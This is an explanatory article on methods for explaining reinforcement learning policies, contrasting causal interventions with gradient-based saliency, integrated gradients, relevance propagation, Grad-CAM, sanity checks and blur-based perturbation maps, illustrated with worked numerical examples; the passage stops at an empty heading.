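# Intervention-based and gradient-based explanation of reinforcement learning policies

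## What it means for an input to influence a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment to collect as much reward as possible. The environment can be a video game, a simulated car or a greenhouse. Training produces a policy, the function that turns the agent's observations into an action or a probability for each action. The policy is now usually a neural network, and people cannot tell from its weights why the agent braked or moved left.

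Researchers use two families of methods to explain reinforcement learning policies. Gradient-based methods compute the derivative of a network's output with respect to each of its inputs. Intervention-based methods change something, such as a patch of the screen, the position of an object in the game, or the action itself, and record what happens. Researchers use both to support claims like "the ball influenced the move", which can mean several things. Even in a system of three equations and a coin toss, measuring influence under each meaning gives a different number, and one number has the opposite sign from the others.

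### The agent loop and its outputs

The agent observes, acts, receives a reward and observes again. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the observation is typically a few recent screen images, and the actions include moving the paddle left, moving it right and keeping it still.

The network computes a logit, or raw score, for each action. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for left, stay and right become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The agent either takes the most probable action or samples one according to these probabilities. Many agents also predict the return, which is the total reward over an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action now and following the policy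 afterwards. The state-value estimate is the expected return from the current state when the policy chooses the current action too.

An explanation can target any of these. The network computes all of them except the return the agent actually collects. That return depends on both the network and the environment, sometimes over thousands of steps, and can be found only by continuing the episode.

### From game state to action and back

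Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, set out the causal chain for an agent that plays from images. It begins with the game state, meaning the simulator's own variables, such as positions, score and lives. A drawing routine turns these into pixels. The network turns the pixels into logits, a selection rule turns the logits into an action, and the action helps to determine the next game state, from which the routine draws the next image:

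game state → pixels → network → logits → action → next game state

An experimenter can intervene at any link in this chain. If they move the ball in the game state, the routine draws it correctly in its new place. If they blur the ball in the pixels, the ball in the simulator is unchanged, but the network receives an unrealistic input, an image that the game may never be able to draw. They can also overwrite a number partway through the network's computation, or push the paddle right when the network chose left. Changing the action comes too late to affect the computation for that frame, but it may change the next frame and everything after it. Saliency maps, the heat maps that score each region of an input by its effect on the output, mostly come from changes to the pixels, and Atrey and colleagues use the chain to question what people infer from these maps.

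Some agents receive no images, only a short list of numbers such as speed and distance. The chain is then shorter, but the car's speed and the speed reading that goes into the network are still distinct, and one can change the reading without directly changing the car's speed.

### Seeing, setting and supposing

A structural causal model makes these distinctions exact. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and background noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. The equations change only when someone intervenes. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Conditioning on X = x leaves all the equations unchanged and selects the cases in which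 X happened to be x, which may differ from the other cases in other ways too.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that waters a crop. A simplified version with made-up numbers is enough to show how the concepts differ. Soil quality U is 1 (poor) in half of the fields and 3 (good) in the other half, and the agent cannot observe it. Good soil holds water, so humidity H is 3 on poor soil and 4 on good soil. Crop weight is C = H + U. Under its policy, the agent pours A = 2C − H units of water, giving more to heavier crops and less where the ground is already damp.

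In a field with poor soil, humidity is 3, crop weight is 4, and the agent pours 5 units. How much would it pour if humidity were 4?

| What one does | Crop weight | Water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look up the fields where humidity is 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Set humidity to 4 in a field picked at random | 5 or 7 | 6 or 10, on average 8 |
| Suppose humidity had been 4 in this very field | 5 | 6 |
| Change only the humidity reading, keep crop weight at 4 | 4 | 4 |

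Looking up the damp fields is conditioning. It gives 10 because the damp fields also have good soil, which accounts for four of the five extra units. Setting humidity by hand removes the link between humidity and soil, and gives an average of 8. The effect of humidity is the difference between this average and the average when humidity is set to 3 in a random field. Setting it to 3 gives 5 or 9, so 7 on average, which means one unit of humidity adds one unit of water.

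The supposition about this particular field is a counterfactual. Wang and colleagues compute it by first recovering the background from what happened (here C − H = 1, so the soil is poor) and then intervening on humidity with that background in place. Without the recovery step, an intervention gives only an average over all possible backgrounds. Recovery is trivial for a policy network on its own, because anyone can run the same weights on the same input with one entry changed. It is harder for the environment, where one needs either a model good enough to infer the noise or a simulator that restarts from the same point with the same random numbers.

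The last two rows of the table differ in whether the crop is allowed to respond. The direct effect of an input is the change in the action when that input changes and all the others stay fixed, here 4 − 5 = −1. The total effect is the change in the action when a variable changes and everything that depends on it responds, here 6 − 5 = +1. Both numbers are correct, and whether humidity makes this agent pour more or less depends on which effect is meant. Someone checking how the network uses its humidity input needs the direct effect, which is the coefficient of H in the policy. Someone predicting how the agent will behave in a wet year needs the total effect.

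An input can also have no direct effect on the action but still affect it through another input. Wang and colleagues describe a car that must stop at the end of a road. Its inputs include the distance X from the start and the distance D to the end, but the policy chooses between full acceleration and full braking based on D alone. The direct effect of X is therefore zero at every step, and a saliency method would give it a score of zero. In their causal model, however, X determines D, and the score of X peaks at 0.502, the same as D's, around the moment when the car switches from accelerating to braking. This result depends on the arrow that the researchers drew from X to D.

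Association, intervention and counterfactual form Pearl's hierarchy, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Bareinboim, Correa and their co-authors prove that data from a lower level are almost always not enough to answer questions at a higher level. For example, the watering agent's records contain two kinds of field, with humidity (H), crop weight (C) and water (A) at 3, 4, 5 and at 4, 7, 10. The policy A = 2C − H fits these records, but so does A = 5H − 10, which ignores the crop and has a direct effect of humidity of +5. More records from the same kinds of field cannot distinguish the two policies, but changing a single input would. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write about language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, but their practical rule that evidence from one level does not support claims at the next also applies here.

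### When conditioning and intervening agree

Looking up values and setting them give the same result in one case, when both readings are specified. With humidity at 4 and crop weight at 7, the water is 2 × 7 − 4 = 10, whether we condition on those values or set them. Soil doesn't affect the result because it can influence the action only through the two readings.

This holds for any policy if we set its complete input. *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* (2008) defines a causal network by the general condition that, given the values of all its direct causes, a variable has the same distribution with or without an intervention. *Multi-Domain Sampling With Applications to Structural Inference of Bayesian Networks* (2011) states that once an experimenter has fixed all the direct causes of a variable, interventions on any other variables leave its distribution unchanged. The direct causes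 of an action are the policy's inputs, plus a random draw if the policy is random, so a complete input determines the action or its probabilities.

The combination in the last row of the table, humidity 4 with crop weight 4, never occurs in these fields. There are therefore no cases to look up and the conditional answer does not exist, but the policy still returns a number. Atrey and colleagues warn that a learned network may not be well-defined on images that the game could not have produced. Strictly speaking, the network is defined on those images, because it returns logits for any array of the right size, but training has not shaped those logits.

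The agreement also bears on how to classify saliency methods. Wang and colleagues write the saliency score of feature i as

| (action given the full state, with feature i shifted by δ) − (actual action) | / δ

and call it associational, because the formula conditions on the state where theirs intervenes. That label seems too harsh. The formula conditions on the complete input, and running a network on an altered input is an intervention on that input, so the score is a causal quantity, namely a direct effect per unit of change. Their other way of putting it, that saliency captures direct effects and their own method total effects, is the accurate one. They also give conditions under which the two methods coincide: the feature causes no other feature, the policy is deterministic, and there are no background variables.

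*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) reaches a similar view for ordinary prediction programs. It distinguishes the true features of an object from the values plugged into the algorithm. The plugged-in values cause the output, whatever causes what in the outside world, so one can compute the effect of setting them without knowing anything about that world. Conditioning on only part of the input, however, can make an input look influential when the program ignores it. In the paper's example, a program has two inputs, each 0 or 1 and always equal, and outputs a copy of the first. Among the cases where the second input is 1, the average output is 1. If one instead sets the second input to 1 and lets the first vary as usual, the average output stays at 1/2.

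Observing an input and setting it can also give different results when a policy has a memory. Suppose a policy's logit for "go" is the current light reading plus the remembered one. In a slowly changing scene, when the light is on (reading 1), the remembered reading is usually 1 too, so the logit is usually 2. If someone switches the light on in a dark scene, the remembered reading is still 0, so the logit is 1. The policy's complete input includes its memory, and setting only the current observation leaves that memory unchanged.

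Hidden events cause a similar problem when the action is the cause and the next state or the reward is the effect. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a storeroom that is either full or empty. A hidden handling error, present on 90 per cent of days, flips the manager's decision whether to reorder and also affects the next day's stock. If the records show an empty storeroom and no order, there can have been no error that day, and the chance of a full storeroom the next day is 0.1. If an outside controller blocks the order on an empty day, the chance of an error is still 90 per cent, and the chance of a full storeroom the next day is 0.82. The two probabilities differ by a factor of about eight even though the stock and the order, the only variables a standard model of the problem would contain, are the same in both cases.

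The clinic example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows that actions can also rank differently in recorded data than under intervention. Patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 or over and treatment 1 to the rest. Under treatment 0, patients recover if they are younger than 0.4. Under treatment 1, they recover if they are younger than 0.3, which is one of the values the example allows. In the records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, compared with 37.5 per cent on treatment 1. If treatments were assigned without regard to age, the recovery rates would be 40 per cent for treatment 0 and 30 per cent for treatment 1, so treatment 0 is better overall.

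### Which variable, what value, which output

Measuring an input's influence on a policy requires choosing which variable to change, what to change it to, and what to measure afterwards. Explanation methods differ most in these choices.

The variable we choose to change determines what can change in response. For example, changing the actual humidity lets the crop grow, but changing only the humidity reading does not affect the crop.

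The replacement value matters just as much. Janzing and colleagues point out that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying what the input should have been instead. For example, if a car brakes at less than 50 metres from an obstacle and is now at 60, changing the distance to 55 has no effect, but changing it to 45 makes the car brake. *Null importance* (2026) addresses this by defining a feature as causally relevant if setting it to two different values gives different output distributions for at least one pair of values, and as null if no pair does. A single change that alters the output therefore proves that the feature is relevant, but a single change that doesn't is only weak evidence that it is null.

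The chosen action is a coarse measure of influence because it often stays the same when an input changes. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on blackjack and shifted the player's hand by one point. At most steps the agent's choice to draw or stick did not change, so the hand scored zero even though it is central to the game. Scores based on Q-values did show the hand's influence. But Q-values can overstate an input's influence on the choice of action. Pests lower a crop's expected yield however much the agent waters it, so they change the Q-values of all actions without affecting which action is best. Logits can also change without affecting the policy. For example, raising them from 2, 1 and 0 to 5, 4 and 3 leaves every action probability unchanged.

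A gradient is one setting of these choices. It is the limit of the change in an output divided by the change δ in the input, as δ shrinks towards zero. Suppose a logit is the square of an input x, and x is 3. Raising x by 1 raises the logit by 7. Raising x by 0.1 raises the logit by 6.1 per unit, raising it by 0.01 gives 6.01 per unit, and the derivative is 6. Setting x to zero, as methods that mask an input roughly do, lowers the logit by 9, or 3 per unit. All of these are correct effects of intervening on x, and they differ because the interventions differ in size.

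Derivatives can measure total effects as well as direct ones. In the watering example, the derivative of the policy A = 2C − H with respect to H is −1, the direct effect. Substituting the equation for the crop, C = H + U, gives A = H + 2U, whose derivative with respect to H is +1, the total effect. In practice, people differentiate only the network, because they can seldom differentiate the game that produces its inputs. They also need a smooth output. The chosen action changes in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, and gradient methods use logits or values instead. Interventions can measure the effect on the action or the whole return, but each change requires another run of the network or the game.

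## Reading influence from gradients

A derivative describes the effect of a very small intervention on one input, and computing it for a neural network takes little computation. Backpropagation, which is already used to train the network, starts from one output and applies the chain rule layer by layer down to the input, so one backward pass gives the derivative of that output with respect to every pixel. An Atari agent typically receives four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and changing them one at a time would take 28,224 extra runs of the network.

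However, maps of raw derivatives tend to be noisy, and an input that clearly matters can have a derivative of zero. Researchers have found several ways to address these problems, but the resulting scores do not always match the effect of changing the input.

### The Jacobian and the choice of output

The Jacobian of a network is the table of derivatives of all its outputs with respect to all its inputs. Jacobian saliency picks one output f and scores each input i of the observation s by the size of its derivative:

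saliency of input i = |∂f(s) / ∂sᵢ|

Taking the absolute value discards the direction. An input scores 2 whether a small increase δ raises or lowers the output by 2δ.

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought this method from image classification to game-playing agents. Atrey and colleagues describe it as the Jacobian of the logits, but the original maps used two other outputs. A dueling network splits partway up into two streams. One estimates the state value V. The other estimates the advantage A of each action, meaning how much better that action is than what the policy does on average. The network then combines them into Q-values:

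Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A(s, ·) over all actions)

Wang, Schaul and colleagues computed one map from the derivatives of V and another from the derivatives of A for the action with the highest advantage. They overlaid both in red on frames from the driving game Enduro. The value map was bright on the score and on the road, especially at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was mostly dark when the road ahead was empty and bright when a car was directly in front. These patterns make sense because steering hardly matters on an empty road, while a distant car already affects how many points the agent can expect.

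A distant car can change every Q-value without affecting which action is best, as pests can for the watering agent. In a made-up example, let h be the brightness of a car on the horizon and c the brightness of a car directly ahead. Suppose V = 15 − 2h − 3c, and the advantage is 0.5c for steering left and −0.5c for steering right. Then Q(left) = 15 − 2h − 2.5c and Q(right) = 15 − 2h − 3.5c. The derivative of Q(left) with respect to h is −2, but the difference Q(left) − Q(right) is c, so its derivative is 0 with respect to h and 1 with respect to c. Differentiating the difference between two actions' scores therefore shows which inputs affect the choice between them.

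In real agents this difference can be tiny. In the submarine game Seaquest, Wang, Schaul and colleagues found an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best Q-values, while the average state value was about 15. A map of a single Q-value could therefore consist almost entirely of things that affect the value but not the choice.

With two actions, the derivative of one action's probability p is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the difference between the logits. If that difference rises by 1 per unit of input, p rises by 0.25 per unit when p is 0.5, but only by about 0.01 per unit when p is 0.99. A map of probability gradients therefore fades as the agent becomes more certain. Using logits instead avoids this fading, but the map then also shows changes that raise all logits equally and leave the policy unchanged.

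The derivative of whichever output we choose measures only a direct effect, which is how fast the output changes on this frame if one input changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. But moving the ball ten pixels in the game empties one patch of the screen and fills another, which changes many pixels at once by a large amount. The derivatives on the current frame may not predict the effect of that change.

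### Saturation and integrated gradients

Nor does a derivative of zero prove that an input is irrelevant. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a network built from ReLUs, the standard building block max(0, z), computes a function f that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2, f is flat, so its gradient is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, also gives 0. Yet setting x to 0 lowers f from 1 to 0. An agent's braking logit could saturate in the same way. Once an obstacle is close enough, a small change in its distance would not change the logit, even though the obstacle is the only reason the agent brakes.

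Integrated gradients avoid this by collecting gradients along a path. We choose a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of features, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from it to the actual input x. The attribution of input i is its total change along the path times its average gradient:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 and x = 2, f rises along the first half of the path and is flat along the second. The average gradient is 1/2, so the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the same as the effect of setting x to 0. In practice, a sum replaces the integral. Four points at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 have gradients of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which again average 1/2. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 gradient computations, so the method takes more computation than a plain gradient but far less than changing every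 pixel separately.

The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. With a single input, the attribution therefore equals the effect of setting that input to its baseline. With several inputs the two can differ, so integrated gradients do not predict what happens when we remove one input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with both baselines at 0. Integrated gradients assign 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂ because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. But setting either input to 0 while leaving the other unchanged lowers the output from 1 to 0.

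The scores also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, the path consists of darkened copies of the frame, which the game may never draw, so the average includes gradients at unrealistic inputs. A pixel that is already black always scores zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. If a Breakout agent aimed at a black gap in the bricks, this method would score the gap's pixels zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method with axioms because they doubted the available experiments. When removing highlighted pixels lowers a score, the cause may be the strange image, the network or the attribution method, and the experiment cannot separate them. They argued that among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the straight-line version always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom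 and Razaviyayn, 2023) points to later counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and gives four sets of axioms under which the method is unique. These results cover how to divide credit for a given baseline but not how to choose one.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the value of an output instead of its slope. It passes that value back through the network, and each neuron's relevance goes to the neurons below it in proportion to their contributions:

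Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer, and qᵢⱼ is the share of it contributed by neuron i in the lower layer. For each j the shares add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The resulting maps are usually sharper than gradient maps.

Different versions of LRP divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs differently. Suppose a neuron has activity 2, made up of contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from three inputs, and its relevance is also 2. One common rule uses only the positive contributions and gives the inputs 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The third input gets zero, although removing it would raise the neuron's activity to 4. A second rule doubles the positive shares and subtracts the negative ones, giving 3, 1 and −2, which here match the contributions.

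Sundararajan and colleagues classify LRP as a method that deals with saturation, because it uses whole differences from a baseline, which can span flat regions. But the two rules above do not solve their example. At x = 2 the output comes entirely from the constant 1, so the rules assign all the relevance to the constant and none to x.

Their main objection is that two networks with identical outputs can receive different LRP maps. This can happen because LRP replaces derivatives with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not generally hold. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are pixel values that are never negative, a network that computes max(0, x₁) and one that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₂) both output x₁. When both pixels are 1, LRP with the positive-only rule gives all the relevance to x₁ in the first network. In the second, it gives all the relevance to the unit that adds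 the pixels, then divides it equally between them. So x₂ scores 0.5 even though changing it never changes the output. The gradients with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 in both networks. A high relevance score therefore doesn't prove that intervening on the input would have any effect.

### Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation

Grad-CAM reduces noise by working above the level of pixels. In a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, each filter produces a feature map recording where it responds. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the chosen output over all positions in a feature map to get a weight for that map. It then adds up the weighted maps, replaces negative totals with zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the image:

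αₖ = average over positions of ∂y / ∂Aᵏ

heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −1. At one position their activities are 4 and 1, so the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1. At another position their activities are 0 and 1, so the sum is −1, which the heat map shows as 0.

Averaging over positions suits photographs, where a dog's label doesn't depend on where it stands, but it suits games less well. If a ball on the left raises the logit for moving left and a ball on the right lowers it, the derivatives for the ball's feature map might be +1 in the left half and −1 in the right. Their average is zero, so the ball disappears from the heat map even though its position determines the action.

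Guided backpropagation instead removes noise by setting negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. This keeps the signals that would raise the output and produces clean maps, but the result is no longer a derivative of the output. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Grad-CAM map. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers have used both Grad-CAM and integrated gradients on reinforcement learning agents, and Grad-CAM needs no retraining or change to the network.

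### Scrambling the weights

A saliency map can look clean and still explain a network poorly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some saliency maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses neither a trained network nor training data. They proposed a parameter-randomisation check, which compares the map for a trained network with the map computed after its weights are replaced with random ones. If the map barely changes, it cannot be explaining what the network learned, because the randomised network has learned nothing. In the main version of the check, they randomised the layers one after another from the output down and compared the maps at each stage.

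They ran the check on image classifiers. Scrambling layers changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, as it should. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave almost the same maps however many layers they scrambled. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of scrambling, but the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after scrambling fell to zero almost at once.

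The mixture arises because the gradients are multiplied by the input, so a pixel with value zero scores zero whatever its gradient. If four pixels have values 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.8 and gradients of 2, −1, 3 and 1, gradient times input is 1.8, 0, 0 and 0.8. With scrambled gradients of −1, 2, 1 and −2, it is −0.9, 0, 0 and −1.6. The signs have flipped, but the same two pixels stand out, and a heat map that shows only absolute values will look much the same.

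In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, although the label had nothing to do with the digit.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of this, reporting that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified during backpropagation responded to scrambling. But in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the scrambling check ranks methods differently from a test by intervention. They covered parts of images with blurred patches and measured how the output changed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted these changes clearly better than plain gradients,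 gradient times input or integrated gradients.

One reason they give is that the check rewards noise. A common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For identical maps the factor is 1. For unrelated random maps the covariance is zero, and with variances of 1 and C = 0.01 the factor is about 0.005. Pure noise thus gets a nearly perfect result on the check while explaining nothing, and noisy gradient maps benefit for the same reason.

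Binder and colleagues also point out that scrambling only the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, scrambled or not, so an accurate map should leave the lake dark in both cases. In a network with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, scrambling that layer may hardly alter the outputs, so an accurate map should hardly change.

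This second argument cannot explain why a map stays the same when every layer is random. That may happen because the picture contains a single object, which leaves both trained and random networks little else to respond to. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tests this with images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. So a method may fail the check because of the choice of images, or pass it because of noise. The check is still used, with adjustments. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the same top-down scrambling but leaves out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues.

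### Gradient maps of game-playing agents

All these checks used classifiers. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) compared six gradient methods on agents trained to play Breakout and Seaquest, and judged the maps by eye. Plain gradients mixed the important objects with a lot of noise. Guided backpropagation gave the clearest and steadiest maps.

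The maps helped the researchers find bugs. In one dueling agent, the gradients in the value stream were strong but chaotic, which led them to a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in how the streams merged. The agent was already scoring more than 3,000 points in Seaquest, so its score would not have revealed either error. The maps also gave hints about strategy. Another Seaquest agent had learned to stay at one depth and shoot left or right, and its gradients were much stronger around a fish at that depth than around the others. The same agent's value stream had gradients on the oxygen bar, so the bar affected its estimate of future reward, although the agent had never learned to surface for air.

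Grad-CAM did less well at explaining particular actions. The researchers expected it to highlight the fish the agent was chasing or avoiding, but it did not. They suspect combining all the feature maps hid the differences. Averaging over positions may also have contributed, since a fish to the left and a fish to the right require different moves.

Rosynski and colleagues conclude that the findings of Adebayo and colleagues about guided backpropagation do not seem to apply to reinforcement learning, but their evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. The bugs they found suggest that the maps depend on the network to some extent, but the experiments they list do not include scrambling the weights. In the closest experiment, they compared maps from a Seaquest agent saved after 325 episodes with maps from one saved after 5,300, but they did so visually, without a similarity score.

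### Training a policy to have clearer gradients

Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, retrain the policy instead of repairing the maps. Blur-based saliency, which blurs a patch of the image and measures the change in the policy, gave them clean maps but was too slow for uses such as driving. They wanted to produce similar maps with one backward pass.

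They first compute blur maps for a sample of states from a trained policy. Then they train a new policy from random weights with two aims. It should give nearly the same action probabilities as the old one, and it should have small gradients wherever the old policy's blur map is dark. The quantity that training minimises is

average over inputs of (gradient score, counted only where blur score ≤ λ) + α × KL(old policy, new policy)

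Both scores run from 0 to 1, and λ is a threshold. KL measures how far apart the two sets of action probabilities are, and α sets the balance between the terms. For instance, if three inputs have blur scores of 1, 0.6 and 0.05 and gradient scores of 0.8, 1 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.1 penalises only the third. The first term is then 0.7 / 3, or about 0.23.

In a small grid world where a red agent must fetch a green object, the original policy's gradient maps were noisy, while the new policy's maps showed mainly the agent and its target. In Breakout, the new policy's maps showed mainly the paddle and the ball. Xing and colleagues also report that the new policies withstand several adversarial attacks better than the originals. This fits with the training, which reduces gradients on the background so that small changes there have less effect.

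The clear maps describe the new policy, which behaves much like the old one but has different gradients by design. They therefore cannot show how sensitive the old network was to the background. Their agreement with the blur maps is also not independent confirmation, because the blur maps were the training target.

The gradient score they use can also miss an input that affects the choice of action. It multiplies each action's probability by the derivative of that probability, adds these products over all actions and takes the absolute value. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and an input shifts probability from the first to the second. The input's score is proportional to 0.4 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = 0, although the input determines which action is most probable.

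### Following relevance through training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) use saliency to compare agents and follow them through training, instead of interpreting single frames. They mainly use LRP for attribution, and repeat key results with plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and blur-based saliency. They use "attention" to mean a relevance score for each object, which is unrelated to the attention layers in some networks.

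They compute it in two steps. LRP first divides the output's relevance among the neurons of the last hidden layer, and they keep the neurons that account for 90 per cent of it. A second pass traces each of those neurons back to the pixels. An object's score is the sum of its pixels' scores, weighted by each neuron's relevance and averaged over 50 inputs. If two neurons have relevance 0.6 and 0.3, and the ball's pixels total 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second, the ball's score on that input is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. Because the 50 inputs stay the same throughout training, any change in the scores must come from the weights, which partly answers the worry about edge detectors.

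They chose LRP because it puts more relevance on game objects, while each of the other three methods put over 60 per cent on the background in their Pong games. This makes LRP's maps easier to read but not more accurate, since a network may be sensitive to the background. The gradient comparison also measures the sensitivity of the last hidden layer, not of any particular action.

They used altered Pong games to test whether rewards change these scores. The standard version has one ball. Another version adds a second ball that earns no reward. In a third, the agent gains a point for hitting the second ball and loses one for missing it. After training 50 agents on each version, the researchers found that the first ball had higher relevance when only it brought reward, and the second ball had higher relevance when both did. The unrewarded ball still had some relevance. The other saliency methods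 gave the same overall pattern.

The researchers gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials each, in which an agent could reach one ball or the other but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with the higher relevance score, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference. Agents trained with the unrewarded ball still sometimes hit it.

The experiment supports a link between what an agent is trained to do and where LRP puts relevance. It does not isolate the effect of reward, because in the third game the second ball also passes through the opponent's paddle instead of bouncing off. The difference in training changed both the relevance and the behaviour, so their agreement does not prove that the second ball's pixels caused any particular move. Testing that would require changing those pixels and seeing whether the move changed.

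The study comes closer to this in Breakout, where the researchers compared four training algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values from a store of past experience, ended with about 60 per cent of relevance on the bricks. A2C and PPO, which train the policy directly on fresh experience, ended with about 20 per cent. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score, while the others lost hardly any. Recolouring the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any agent. Shrinking the store of past experience lowered DQN's relevance on the bricks and made it more robust to the new colours, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

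## Altering pixels and measuring the response

Perturbation saliency measures how an agent's output responds to a visible change in the input, rather than to the infinitely small change used to define a derivative. It requires no access to the weights, so it also works on programs without gradients, such as the chess engine Stockfish. But saliency maps of the same agent can differ greatly depending on what replaces the altered pixels and how the method scores the change in output.

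### Blurring a patch of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, turned to perturbation because Jacobian maps of their agents were hard to interpret. Earlier work on image classifiers had covered patches with grey squares. A grey square removes information but also adds edges and a colour of its own, which might, for example, make a classifier more confident that a picture contains an elephant. Greydanus and colleagues blur the patch instead:

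altered frame = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask M has values between 0 and 1, which are highest at the chosen location and fall off around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Suppose a pixel of the ball has brightness 1 in the frame and 0.2 in the blurred copy. Where the mask is 0.9, the pixel becomes 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28. Where the mask is 0.1, it becomes 0.92. The researchers interpret this blurring as making the policy less certain about where the ball is.

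The score of a location is half the squared change in the logits, added up over all actions:

score = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

Here zₐ is the logit of action a on the original frame and z′ₐ is its logit on the altered one. Using probabilities instead of logits gave less sharp maps. A second map uses half the squared change in the state-value estimate. The agents' networks output both the logits and this estimate, so each run on an altered frame contributes to both maps.

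A frame of 80 by 80 pixels has 6,400 locations. Greydanus and colleagues sample every fifth pixel in each direction, which requires 16 × 16 = 256 forward passes on altered copies of each frame, plus one on the original. A video of 2,000 frames therefore takes more than 500,000 passes. A gradient map needs only one forward and one backward pass per frame.

The blur score is still related to the gradient. When the frame changes from I to I′, each logit changes by approximately

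z(I′) − z(I) ≈ ∇z(I) · (I′ − I)

The right-hand side is the slope of the logit in the direction of the blur, times the step size. Greydanus and colleagues therefore describe their score as a finite-difference version of a directional gradient. An unconstrained gradient can point towards an image that looks like noise, whereas the blur fixes the direction to a change a person can recognise. They suggest this is why their maps are easier to read.

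The approximation fails when the slope of the network's output changes sharply between the two frames. In that case, blurring can be more informative than the gradient. In Sundararajan and colleagues' example, the saturating function has a gradient of zero at x = 2, but a blur that lowers x to 0.5 halves its output.

The size of the step also affects the score. Suppose that at two patches a logit has the same slope in the direction of the blur, 0.1 per unit, but the blur moves the frame by 4 units at one patch and 1 unit at the other. The logit changes by 0.4 and 0.1, which gives scores of 0.08 and 0.005. Small, bright objects therefore tend to score highly partly because blurring changes them so much. A patch in the middle of a large area of uniform colour scores zero, even if the agent would react strongly to an object appearing there.

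### Hint pixels and the Pong agent

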